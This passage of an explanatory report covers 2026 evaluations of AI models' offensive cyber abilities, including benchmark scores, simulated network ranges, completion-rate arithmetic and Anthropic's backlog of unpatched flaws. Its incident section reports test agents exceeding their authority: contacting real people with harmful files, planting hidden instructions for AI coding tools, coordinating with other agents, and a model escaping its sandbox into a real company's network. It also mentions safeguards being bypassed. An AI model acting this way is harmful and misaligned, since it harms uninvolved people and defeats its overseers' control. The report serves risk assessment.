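They first ran a fuzzer on a program until it reached code it had not reached before. They kept the successful input secret and asked the agent to find an input that reached the same place. Every task therefore has at least one solution, and a tool can check the answer exactly. The model is unlikely to have memorised a solution, because the target is a line in one particular build and nobody has published an input that reaches it.

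There are 60 such tasks from 16 programs. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, solved 50% without feedback and 55% with feedback from a tool on how close each attempt had come. Across seven models, feedback raised the average from 19% to 36%. Shi and colleagues tested only models from Chinese developers, so 55% does not establish the limit of what AI could do in 2026. Results also depended heavily on the scaffold. With feedback, Qwen3.7-Max solved 30% of the tasks in one scaffold and none in another.

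A separate test has no fixed target. The agent starts with everything a fuzzer has achieved in 72 hours and has 12 hours to reach more of the code. Its score is the share of the remaining code that it manages to reach:

score = (final coverage − starting coverage) / (100 − starting coverage)

If the fuzzer had covered 60% of a program and the agent raised this to 70%, the agent would score 10/40, or 0.25. The researchers average this score across four measures of coverage, such as lines and functions.

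Five models found 13 different confirmed bugs during these runs. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the highest average coverage score, 0.31, and found the most bugs, seven. Qwen3.7-Max had the lowest score, 0.25, and found none. Coverage is still only a proxy for finding bugs, since an agent can run a faulty line without triggering the flaw, as happened in the CGIF case. The bugs included ordinary errors as well as possible vulnerabilities.

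### The benchmarks and the wider record

In a November 2026 survey drawing on a collection of about 53,000 sources, Lbath and colleagues base their main conclusions on results from real software and use benchmarks as supplementary evidence. They judge that agents, including those running on open-weight models, can now find and confirm flaws without human help as precisely as experts. Where no published rate for experts exists, they set the expert level at about nine correct results in ten. In October 2026, for example, 94.5% of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports on one company's code proved correct.

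The benchmarks also make it possible to compare models over time. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about eight months later, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. The gap may be shorter for exploitation. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts on browser-engine flaws, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic made this comparison, and had little commercial reason to overstate a free competitor's ability. If the comparison is right, anyone could download a model in August with the ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

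Repair is the least measured of the tasks in the survey. DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired 80% of the real flaws in one benchmark, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 81% to 84%. But few reports on real software record how many of an agent's patches prove correct. The survey also leaves out what an attacker might do after proving that a flaw is real, such as moving between machines inside a company's network.

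## March to December 2026: Simulated attacks on whole networks

Taking over one machine is usually only the start of an attack on an organisation. If an intruder used the surname flaw to take over the library's catalogue server, the payroll records might be on a second computer and the backups on a third. To reach them, the intruder would have to find out what else is on the network, obtain a login that works elsewhere and gain higher privileges, perhaps several times over. A cyber range tests whether an agent can do all of this in sequence.

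### How a range is built and scored

Testers build a range from virtual machines connected like an organisation's network, with user accounts, shared files and internal websites. In most ranges they also plant a route, a series of weaknesses that each give the intruder access to something needed to exploit the next. The agent starts on a machine with security tools, receives a goal, and works without human help until it reaches the goal or runs out of tokens. The testers then reset the network for the next run.

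Evaluators can score a run by how many steps the agent completed on the attack route built into the test network, or by whether it reached the end. An agent that completes 31 of 32 steps gets nearly full marks on the first measure and zero on the second. Counting steps helps compare models that never finish. The completion rate better reflects what a victim would care about, although an intruder can do serious harm well before the last step.

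### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Its built-in attack route has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them, or less than 40 minutes per step on average. The best models of 2026 could do longer hacking tasks in isolation.

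In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It completed three of its ten runs, each of which could use up to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 was the next best, with an average of 16 steps and no completed runs. Most of the difference between the two averages comes from the three completed runs, which account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18.

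AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview did not finish it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI points out that estimates of what the best models can do may therefore change noticeably without a new model release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs.

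### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose that an agent has the same probability p of completing each step, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the run. The probability of completing all n steps is

p^n

A small improvement in reliability at each step can double the completion rate. An agent would need to succeed at about 96% of individual steps to finish 30% of runs on a 32-step range, and about 98% to finish 60%.

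An agent that succeeded at each step 73% of the time, Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's expert CTF tasks, would finish only about one run of The Last Ones in 24,000. A typical step of The Last Ones is probably easier than an expert CTF task, but the calculation shows how an agent with impressive scores on single tasks could be almost useless in a long attack. Irregular created *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of multi-step attack scenarios, in response to this problem. The company reports that models often do well at separate tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors.

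Real runs break all three assumptions. The most important is the ban on retries, since an agent that fails at a step can usually try something else. If it gets r independent tries at each step, the probability of finishing becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^r)^n

When p is 73%, allowing two tries per step raises the completion rate from one in 24,000 to about 9%, and allowing three raises it to 53%. An agent does not need to be 96% reliable at each step if it can recognise a failure and has enough tokens to try again.

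The steps also differ in difficulty. Under the no-retry model, Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps, should finish about 46% of its runs, and Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, should finish about 22%. They actually finished 30% and 0%. The shortfall suggests that some of the later steps are harder than the early ones, though ten runs each are too few to be sure. A single very hard step can stop every run, even if the agent is reliable on the others.

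The steps are also not independent. An administrator's password found early on may make several later steps easy, and a wrong belief about the network's layout may undermine every later step. Repeated tries help less when the agent has the layout wrong, because it may keep making the same mistake.

### Larger token budgets

Retries use tokens, so a larger budget should help most on long tasks. Models kept completing more steps of The Last Ones as AISI raised the budget towards 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. Comparisons between models are less certain beyond 10 million tokens, because AISI gave several older models only five runs in that range, compared with ten for the strongest.

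Until recently, models would have wasted most of a budget this size. They lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly, so they soon stopped making progress. In AISI and Irregular's tests on single tasks, models from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers normally allowed. AISI also gave the agents a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work so more of it fitted into the model's limited memory. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

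On those single tasks, each doubling of the token budget brought a similar gain. If ranges follow the same pattern, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improves results about as much as going from 100 million to a billion, at a tenth of the price. An attacker with ten times as much money would then do better, but by much less than the difference in spending suggests. The pattern may not hold everywhere, and AISI notes that METR's results point to some software tasks where extra tokens stop helping.

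### What ten runs can establish

A completion rate from ten runs is very imprecise. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which is reasonably compatible with any true rate from 7% to 65%, the 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 7%, the model would finish three or more of ten runs only about one time in 40. If it were 65%, the model would finish three or fewer about as rarely. The table gives the intervals for the other results.

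| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

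The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better than the older one. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, although the newer version may have succeeded partly because it got past one obstacle that had stopped the older one.

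The intervals reflect only chance variation between runs on one network. They don't measure how much the rate would vary between companies' networks, which is probably a larger source of uncertainty. Testers can narrow the intervals by repeating runs, but they have to build more ranges to learn how the rate varies between networks.

### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) took this second approach. The group, at Fudan University, built eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total and published them so that anyone can repeat the tests. A separate part of the benchmark contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Some of these flaws are zero-days, some are already public, and the researchers planted others.

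The two parts correspond to two stages of an attack. In the web part, the agent works from outside, like an intruder on the internet. At the hardest level, it receives only an address and has to find the application's pages, work out what input they accept and show that a flaw has a real effect. In the network part, the agent receives the address of an entry point and tries to gain control of as much of the network behind it as it can. Not every machine has a flaw, and some networks include antivirus software or honeypots, decoy machines meant to expose an intruder.

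GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, was the best of six systems. It succeeded at 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, the rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Even with these hints it failed at two thirds of the web tasks, so finding where to look was only part of the difficulty.

These percentages count separate tasks, whereas GPT-5.5's 30% on The Last Ones counts complete attacks, so 31.7% and 30% are not comparable. GPT-5.5 did worse on the half of AgentCyberRange that tests gaining access to a network. AISI's first two ranges start after an intruder has gained access, so a high score on either could overstate how often an agent would succeed from the open internet.

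In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents facing some resistance triggered honeypots, left traces that a security team could have noticed, and gave different results from one run to the next. But some changed their attacks until they got past a machine's defences. Agents also found real flaws outside the benchmark's list, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The researchers concluded that the systems of mid-2026 could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

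### Zero Energy

By December, two newer models had gone well beyond these results. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces a range called Zero Energy that has stronger defences and no planted attack route, so an agent can succeed only by finding a way in that the designers did not intend.

The range imitates the computer systems of a fictional company with confidential commercial research. AISI worked on it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. The design process included threat modelling, in which designers list the ways someone might attack a system and plan a defence against each. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's Windows machines are divided into three separately administered groups, for corporate work, network management,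 and research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic and run automatic protection software.

AISI gave each agent a starting machine with a network connection but no login for the company's systems. The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research group and prove it by obtaining a stored form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the agents this objective but no advice on how to reach it.

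GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thought that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped it.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
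| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones. Press reports focused more on its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared that time with the five months AISI had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the network, not breaking into it. No figure is available for how long a human team takes to break into Zero Energy.

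The agents also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They treated the defended services as research problems, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals, and cryptography. The earlier ranges had planted routes, which reward agents for recognising familiar weaknesses, so they may have given agents less reason to experiment. AISI nevertheless regards the change as evidence of better independent problem-solving.

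In a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. But the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed The Last Ones, a weakly defended network. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

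Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate, and 11 in 11 give 72% to 100%. The two models were far more reliable on this network than any earlier model had been on The Last Ones. But all 23 successes came from one network. If it had a single weakness that both models could reliably find, they would succeed every time there and might still fail on other networks. The Zero Energy results also don't show which model has the higher success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much.

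GPT-6 Astra appeared less dependable in Irregular's tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on the multi-step scenarios of CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate test of finding zero-days in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the highest category. These results support AISI's finding of a large improvement between the two models, but they also suggest that GPT-6 Astra would not succeed against every target.

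### A head start and no defenders

Zero Energy was meant to test whether an agent could break in from outside, but a misconfigured router weakened that part of the test. It let the starting machine reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins. The designers had expected the agents to take over an outward-facing machine first. AISI describes the actual starting point as one of assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold inside.

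The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take control of a well-designed network from a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can get that foothold themselves. Starting from a foothold is still realistic, because real intruders can get one in other ways, such as stealing an employee's password. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

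The network had automatic protection software during the runs, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and shutting them out. The earlier ranges were even less protected, with no defenders and no penalty for actions that would normally raise an alarm. In the retry calculation above, an agent with a 73% chance per try and three tries per step finished 53% of its runs. If defenders noticed one failed try in ten and ended the attack whenever they did, the completion rate would fall to about 20%. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a score from an undefended range does not carry over to a defended company, especially if the agent relied on many retries.

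Existing alarms may miss much of what AI agents do on a network. When AISI ran agents against a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity as a security event. This was only one product in one exercise, and a trained team would use more than one product. RAND argues that evaluations should include active defenders, because models may soon solve every range containing only passive, vulnerable machines.

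AISI's other compromises included switching off some Windows protections that isolate sensitive data such as login secrets, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, so the agents may have faced some flaws that software makers had already repaired. Many real organisations are at least that far behind, so the outdated software is more realistic than it sounds.

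The simulated company was also smaller than most real ones and ran everything on its own premises, with no cloud services, real employees or old forgotten systems. Zorz quotes AISI's view that such a network "is unusual today". It is hard to know whether this made the test easier or harder, because a larger network gives an intruder more ways in but also more to search and understand.

Other choices probably made the results too low. AISI describes them as a lower bound, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human expert guiding the agent could improve performance. The agents also had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could decide what to do when an agent gets stuck.

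AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for all these runs, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get them to do. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter restrictions on high-risk hacking help. Only approved security users can access a more permissive version, and OpenAI continues to monitor them. Nobody could enforce such limits on open-weight models, which have recently trailed the best closed models by several months.

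Zero Energy helps to test a threshold in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

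AISI says that its results support the Critical rating, mainly because of the second condition. Whether the results meet that condition depends on what counts as a hardened target. Zero Energy had a careful design and several layers of protection, but it also had the router mistake, disabled Windows features and no active defenders. The results don't directly address the first condition, which concerns many real systems.

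### Agents that reached real systems during tests

Agents under test have also acted against real organisations, which gives some evidence about conditions that a range leaves out. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do.

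AISI examined 122 runs and found 19 cases of such behaviour in ten of them (about 8%), according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Some agents contacted real people and sent them harmful files. Others planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. These methods are basic compared with the research that agents carried out in Zero Energy. An agent can use them without finding an unknown flaw or building an exploit, because they rely on a person opening a file or a tool following instructions it should ignore.

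Agents also left public messages that let other agents, working independently, reuse accounts and other materials. In RAND's own tests, one model had similarly used a different model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. In a real attack, a system that wasn't fully cleaned up after one break-in could be cheaper to break into again.

Faulty test set-ups explained only part of the incident at AISI, because agents also exceeded their authority in correctly configured runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour, which shows how much difference a responding security team can make, although some agents had already reached people outside. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had posted there and to contact affected users. It also announced tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checks that each task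 is solvable.

A more serious case, also from July, involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a model under test discovered previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the company's live network. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it was still preparing for release, was not involved. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber-security services, describes the case as proof that a model can carry out a complete attack in the real world. If its account is right, a model had carried out such an attack, on a company that had not agreed to take part, about four months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

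## April to November 2026: Why most of the flaws found stayed unpatched

When Carlini and colleagues described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, they wrote that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. That figure covered everything the researchers believed the model had found, and they had not yet told anyone about most of those flaws, so it does not show that maintainers were ignoring reports. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted at the time that Anthropic had not said how many of the flaws humans had validated.

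In Anthropic's first detailed figures, from 22 May, the share of flaws left unpatched depends heavily on which total is used. Maintainers had patched 97 of 23,019 candidates, leaving 99.6% unpatched. But Anthropic had reported only 1,596 candidates to maintainers, who had therefore patched 6% of those reported. Many of the 21,423 unreported candidates might not be flaws, because Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces as a candidate before anyone has checked it.

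### Three queues

Suppose a model flags a flaw in the surname box of the library catalogue program. The flaw sits in a queue of unchecked findings until a person reproduces it, and the program's makers probably don't know about it during that time. Once they have a report, the flaw is in a queue of unrepaired flaws until they release a patch. The patch then sits in a queue of uninstalled patches at every library that has not yet updated its server.

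Faster work on one queue can lengthen the next. If Anthropic hired more people to check candidates, maintainers would receive more reports, and if maintainers worked faster, administrators would have more updates to install. Anthropic's figures cover unchecked candidates and unrepaired flaws in open-source software, but not how many users have installed the patches once they are released.

### The figures for May and November

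Anthropic updates its totals every few weeks or months. The table compares the totals for 22 May and 2 November, which are 164 days (about 23.4 weeks) apart.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
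| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |
| Reported but unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 126 |

Anthropic calls the reported flaws "disclosed", but this means only that it has told the maintainers, not that it has published anything.

Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers released about 23 patches, so the backlog of unpatched flaws grew by about 126 a week and roughly tripled. To stop the growth, maintainers would have had to release patches six to seven times as fast, or Anthropic would have had to cut its reports to about 23 a week.

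The patched share of reported flaws nevertheless doubled, from 6% to 12%. Between the two dates, maintainers received 3,491 new reports and patched 532 flaws, or about 15 patches per 100 new reports. The overall share rose because this rate was higher than the 6 per 100 they had managed by May. If the rate stayed at 15 per 100, the patched share would level off near 15% and the backlog would keep growing.

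The unchecked queue is much longer. By 2 November, outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review, leaving at least 28,365 that nobody outside the company had seen. The equivalent figure in May was 19,990.

In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the pace of its first 60 days. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. On the November figures, reporting the remaining 32,879 candidates at 149 a week would take over four years. The real wait should be shorter because some candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates, but the queue had clearly lengthened since June.

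### What the totals count

The May and November totals are not fully comparable, because the May figures covered only flaws found by Mythos Preview, while the November ones include flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic also discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings, and in November it stopped counting these duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. The reported total therefore fell from October to November, and the figure of 149 reports a week understates how many reports maintainers received. VulnCheck counted about 1,670 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings on Anthropic's public ledger. If Anthropic had sent all of them before removing them from the total, maintainers would have received about 2,100 more reports than the 5,087 it lists.

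The outside firms had not checked most of the reports (1,129 of the 1,596 in May and 3,225 of the 5,087 in November). In May, Anthropic said it sent unchecked findings directly to maintainers when they asked for them. By November, it described such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it did so. An unknown number of these unchecked reports are false alarms that maintainers will never patch, so the total of reported but unpatched flaws is higher than the number of real ones.

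Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory, although it uses Claude to look for them in the projects' code. It counts only patches that came after the report, so flaws that maintainers had already repaired are not among the 629.

These totals exclude commercial software. By 22 May, the roughly 50 organisations then using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing had together found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in their software. Anthropic did not say how many of those the organisations had patched.

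VulnCheck tried to check Anthropic's totals against the public ledger, which lists each finding separately. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's summary in early September gave 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. One part of the site also listed 70 CVE records, while another listed 82. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and had not reviewed it enough.

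Anthropic normally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which could explain part of the gap. But on 2 November, when all 421 patches were more than 45 days old and the summary total had risen to 629, the ledger still marked only 217 findings as fixed. Unless Anthropic extended the wait for hundreds of flaws, the ledger was incomplete or used a narrower definition of "fixed". Outsiders can't yet verify most of the patches Anthropic counts.

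VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. This comparison divides the lower count of fixes by the number of candidates, most of which never reached a maintainer. The 99% figure from April has the same problem. A fairer measure of repair is 629 patches among 5,087 reports, which is still a low share but about 20 times the one VulnCheck's comparison implies.

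### How many findings are real

Outside firms confirmed 90.8% of the findings they reviewed by May and 94.2% of those they reviewed by November. VulnCheck doubts the November figure because the ledger contains far more duplicates and withdrawn findings than fixes.

Duplicates give little reason for that doubt. In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that Anthropic later recognised as the same bug as another of its own findings. The bug is real, so the finding still counts as a true positive. But duplicates made up nearly a quarter of the ledger's 7,349 entries, so there are fewer distinct flaws than findings, perhaps far fewer. If the same share of the 28,365 unchecked candidates were duplicates, removing them would leave about 22,000.

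Withdrawn findings are a better reason for doubt, but they make up only 5.7% of the entries, and some were withdrawn because someone else had already reported the issue or because Anthropic edited the details and replaced the entry. The larger problem is that many false alarms may still be on the ledger because maintainers have not yet answered the reports.

The firms decide whether a bug is real, whereas maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability in their project. That depends on whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and what the project promises to protect. The results can differ greatly. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had accepted only six of 34 unreviewed reports from one Anthropic service as vulnerabilities and rejected 19. The 94.2% is therefore good evidence that Claude rarely invents bugs, but it doesn't show that maintainers would treat 94% of its findings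 as security flaws. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives.

### How many are serious

Severity is also disputed. In September, Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Garrity did not say how many findings the comparison covered. They may also be unrepresentative, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory.

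The outside firms appear to agree with Claude much more often. In a table Anthropic published in November, the firms gave the same rating as Claude to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Where they disagreed, the firms chose a lower rating about three times as often as a higher one. Of the 1,430 findings Claude had rated high or critical, the firms kept 1,373 (96%) in those two categories.

The results in May were much less favourable. By then, the firms and Anthropic's staff had reviewed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and had confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as such. They judged 165 not to be real flaws and gave the other 493 a lower rating. Claude may have improved since then, but selection probably explains much of the difference. The November table covers only findings on the ledger, which lists those Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritises serious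 ones. A finding that a firm downgraded to medium was therefore less likely to reach the ledger and appear in the table as a disagreement. The May figure covers everything the reviewers had looked at, so it is probably the better guide to how reliable Claude's ratings are.

Anthropic attributes the gap between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers' to projects having their own severity rules, which Claude can't see. This is plausible, but it also means that someone who knows the project has to review each rating before it's used to decide what to fix first. Judging by the firms' assessments in May and the maintainers' in September, Claude's ratings alone overstate the number of high and critical flaws by roughly 60% to 80%.

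By May, Claude had rated 6,202 open-source findings high or critical. If the firms had confirmed the same share of all of these as of those they checked, nearly 3,900 would have been that serious. Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). They had patched only 22 of the other 1,066 reported flaws (2%), so they were fixing the serious ones first.

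### Why checking and reporting fell behind

In April, within a week of Mythos's announcement, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted an industry veteran who argued that the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. Anthropic's figures have since supported the argument.

The first delay comes from human triage. Models had become much better at finding flaws, with the best scores on CyberGym rising from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic can get more candidates by running more agents, but it needs more specialists to review them faster. It added about 3,100 candidates between 22 May and early September, and nearly 12,000 in the next eight weeks. The outside firms averaged about 190 reviews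 a week over the whole period, less than a third of the average number of new candidates per week.

Many flaws went unreported even after review had confirmed them. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through this route. Not all of the other 4,147 needed a report, but Anthropic says many were real flaws that it had lacked the capacity to report. In May, it was holding 827 confirmed flaws rated high or critical.

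Some of this delay was deliberate. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. Some maintainers had asked for a slower pace, which reduces the backlog of reported flaws but leaves more flaws unreported, so the people who could repair them don't know they exist.

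The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% by 22 May to 71% by 2 November, and the number without a reply rose from 145 to 1,452. Maintainers may not have had time to answer the recent reports. Anthropic attributes the level of replies partly to the growing volume of reports from all sources.

### Why repairs fell behind

In May, Anthropic had good reason to expect more patches soon. It had sent most of its reports within the previous few weeks, so their 90-day deadlines were still weeks away. If a maintainer planned to release a patch on day 60, the flaw counted as unpatched until then, even though the patch would meet the deadline.

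By November this explained much less. All 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were at least 90 days old by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had been for these reports, 967 would still have had no patch on 2 November, apart from any that Anthropic had since removed as duplicates or withdrawn. Maintainers had surely patched some flaws reported later, so the true number was probably higher.

Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a high or critical flaw also leaves out the slowest repairs, because it could include only flaws that already had a patch. Anthropic gave the figure in May, after about three months of searching, when maintainers had patched only 75 such flaws. A flaw that would take six months to patch could not yet have been included.

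A long queue can form even if each repair is fairly quick. Suppose a project's only maintainer can repair one serious flaw every two weeks and receives ten reports at once. The maintainer will patch the last flaw after 140 days, past a 90-day deadline. The 4,458 unpatched flaws were spread over at most 680 projects, an average of at least 6.5 per project, and some projects probably had many more.

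Organisations that repaired their own code moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security to business customers, users patched over 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 97 patches in the open-source programme by the same date. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. The businesses' flaws may also have been easier to repair, but nobody has published a comparison of the two groups. Still, the result suggests that writing the fix is often a small part of the delay, and that much of it goes into getting a report to the right person and finding someone free to deal with it.

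### Independent rediscovery

The danger of a backlog is that someone else will find a flaw on the list before it is patched. Listing a flaw does not by itself put users in more danger, because the flaw already existed. In November, Anthropic said that it was seeing more rediscovery of flaws as models improved and that it no longer expected a flaw to stay private for months.

The size of the queue matters even if the risk for any one flaw is small. If attackers had a 1% chance per month of rediscovering each reported but unpatched flaw, they would have found about 15 a month at the queue's May size and about 45 a month at its November size. The chance that they would find a particular flaw would also grow the longer it stayed unpatched, to about 3% over three months and 11% over a year. The 1% is illustrative, because Anthropic has not published any rediscovery rate.

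The public evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In September, Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws on the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Somebody had presumably found those flaws independently or fixed them by accident while changing the code. AISLE also found a flaw in the cryptography library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. These earlier finders helped fix the flaws, but an attacker with similar tools could have found them just as early and would not have told anyone.

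By Anthropic's definition, the duplicates in the ledger are repeats within its own findings, so VulnCheck's November analysis seems to misread their rise from two to about 1,670 as confirmation that other people were finding the flaws first. The duplicates are still indirect evidence about whether others would find the same flaws. Separate runs of Anthropic's models often found the same bugs, which suggests that the models are much more likely to find some flaws than others. Models from other developers may tend to find different ones, so the overlap between companies is probably smaller. In the CyberGym search for zero-days, however, GPT-5 also found four of the seven that GPT-4.1 found.

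Other organisations were also searching on a large scale by then. The Chinese company Zhipu reported that its model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including system kernels and browser engines, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It is not known how many of these are also among Anthropic's candidates. Attackers can download GLM-5.3 and run the same kind of search. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. When the analysis came out in September, thousands of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found were still unpatched.

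Little of this danger had shown up in known attacks by November. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of those flaws. But they had all been published, and most probably had patches. The count is poor evidence about flaws that are still secret, because defenders may not recognise an attack that uses a flaw they don't know about.

### Deadlines without a patch

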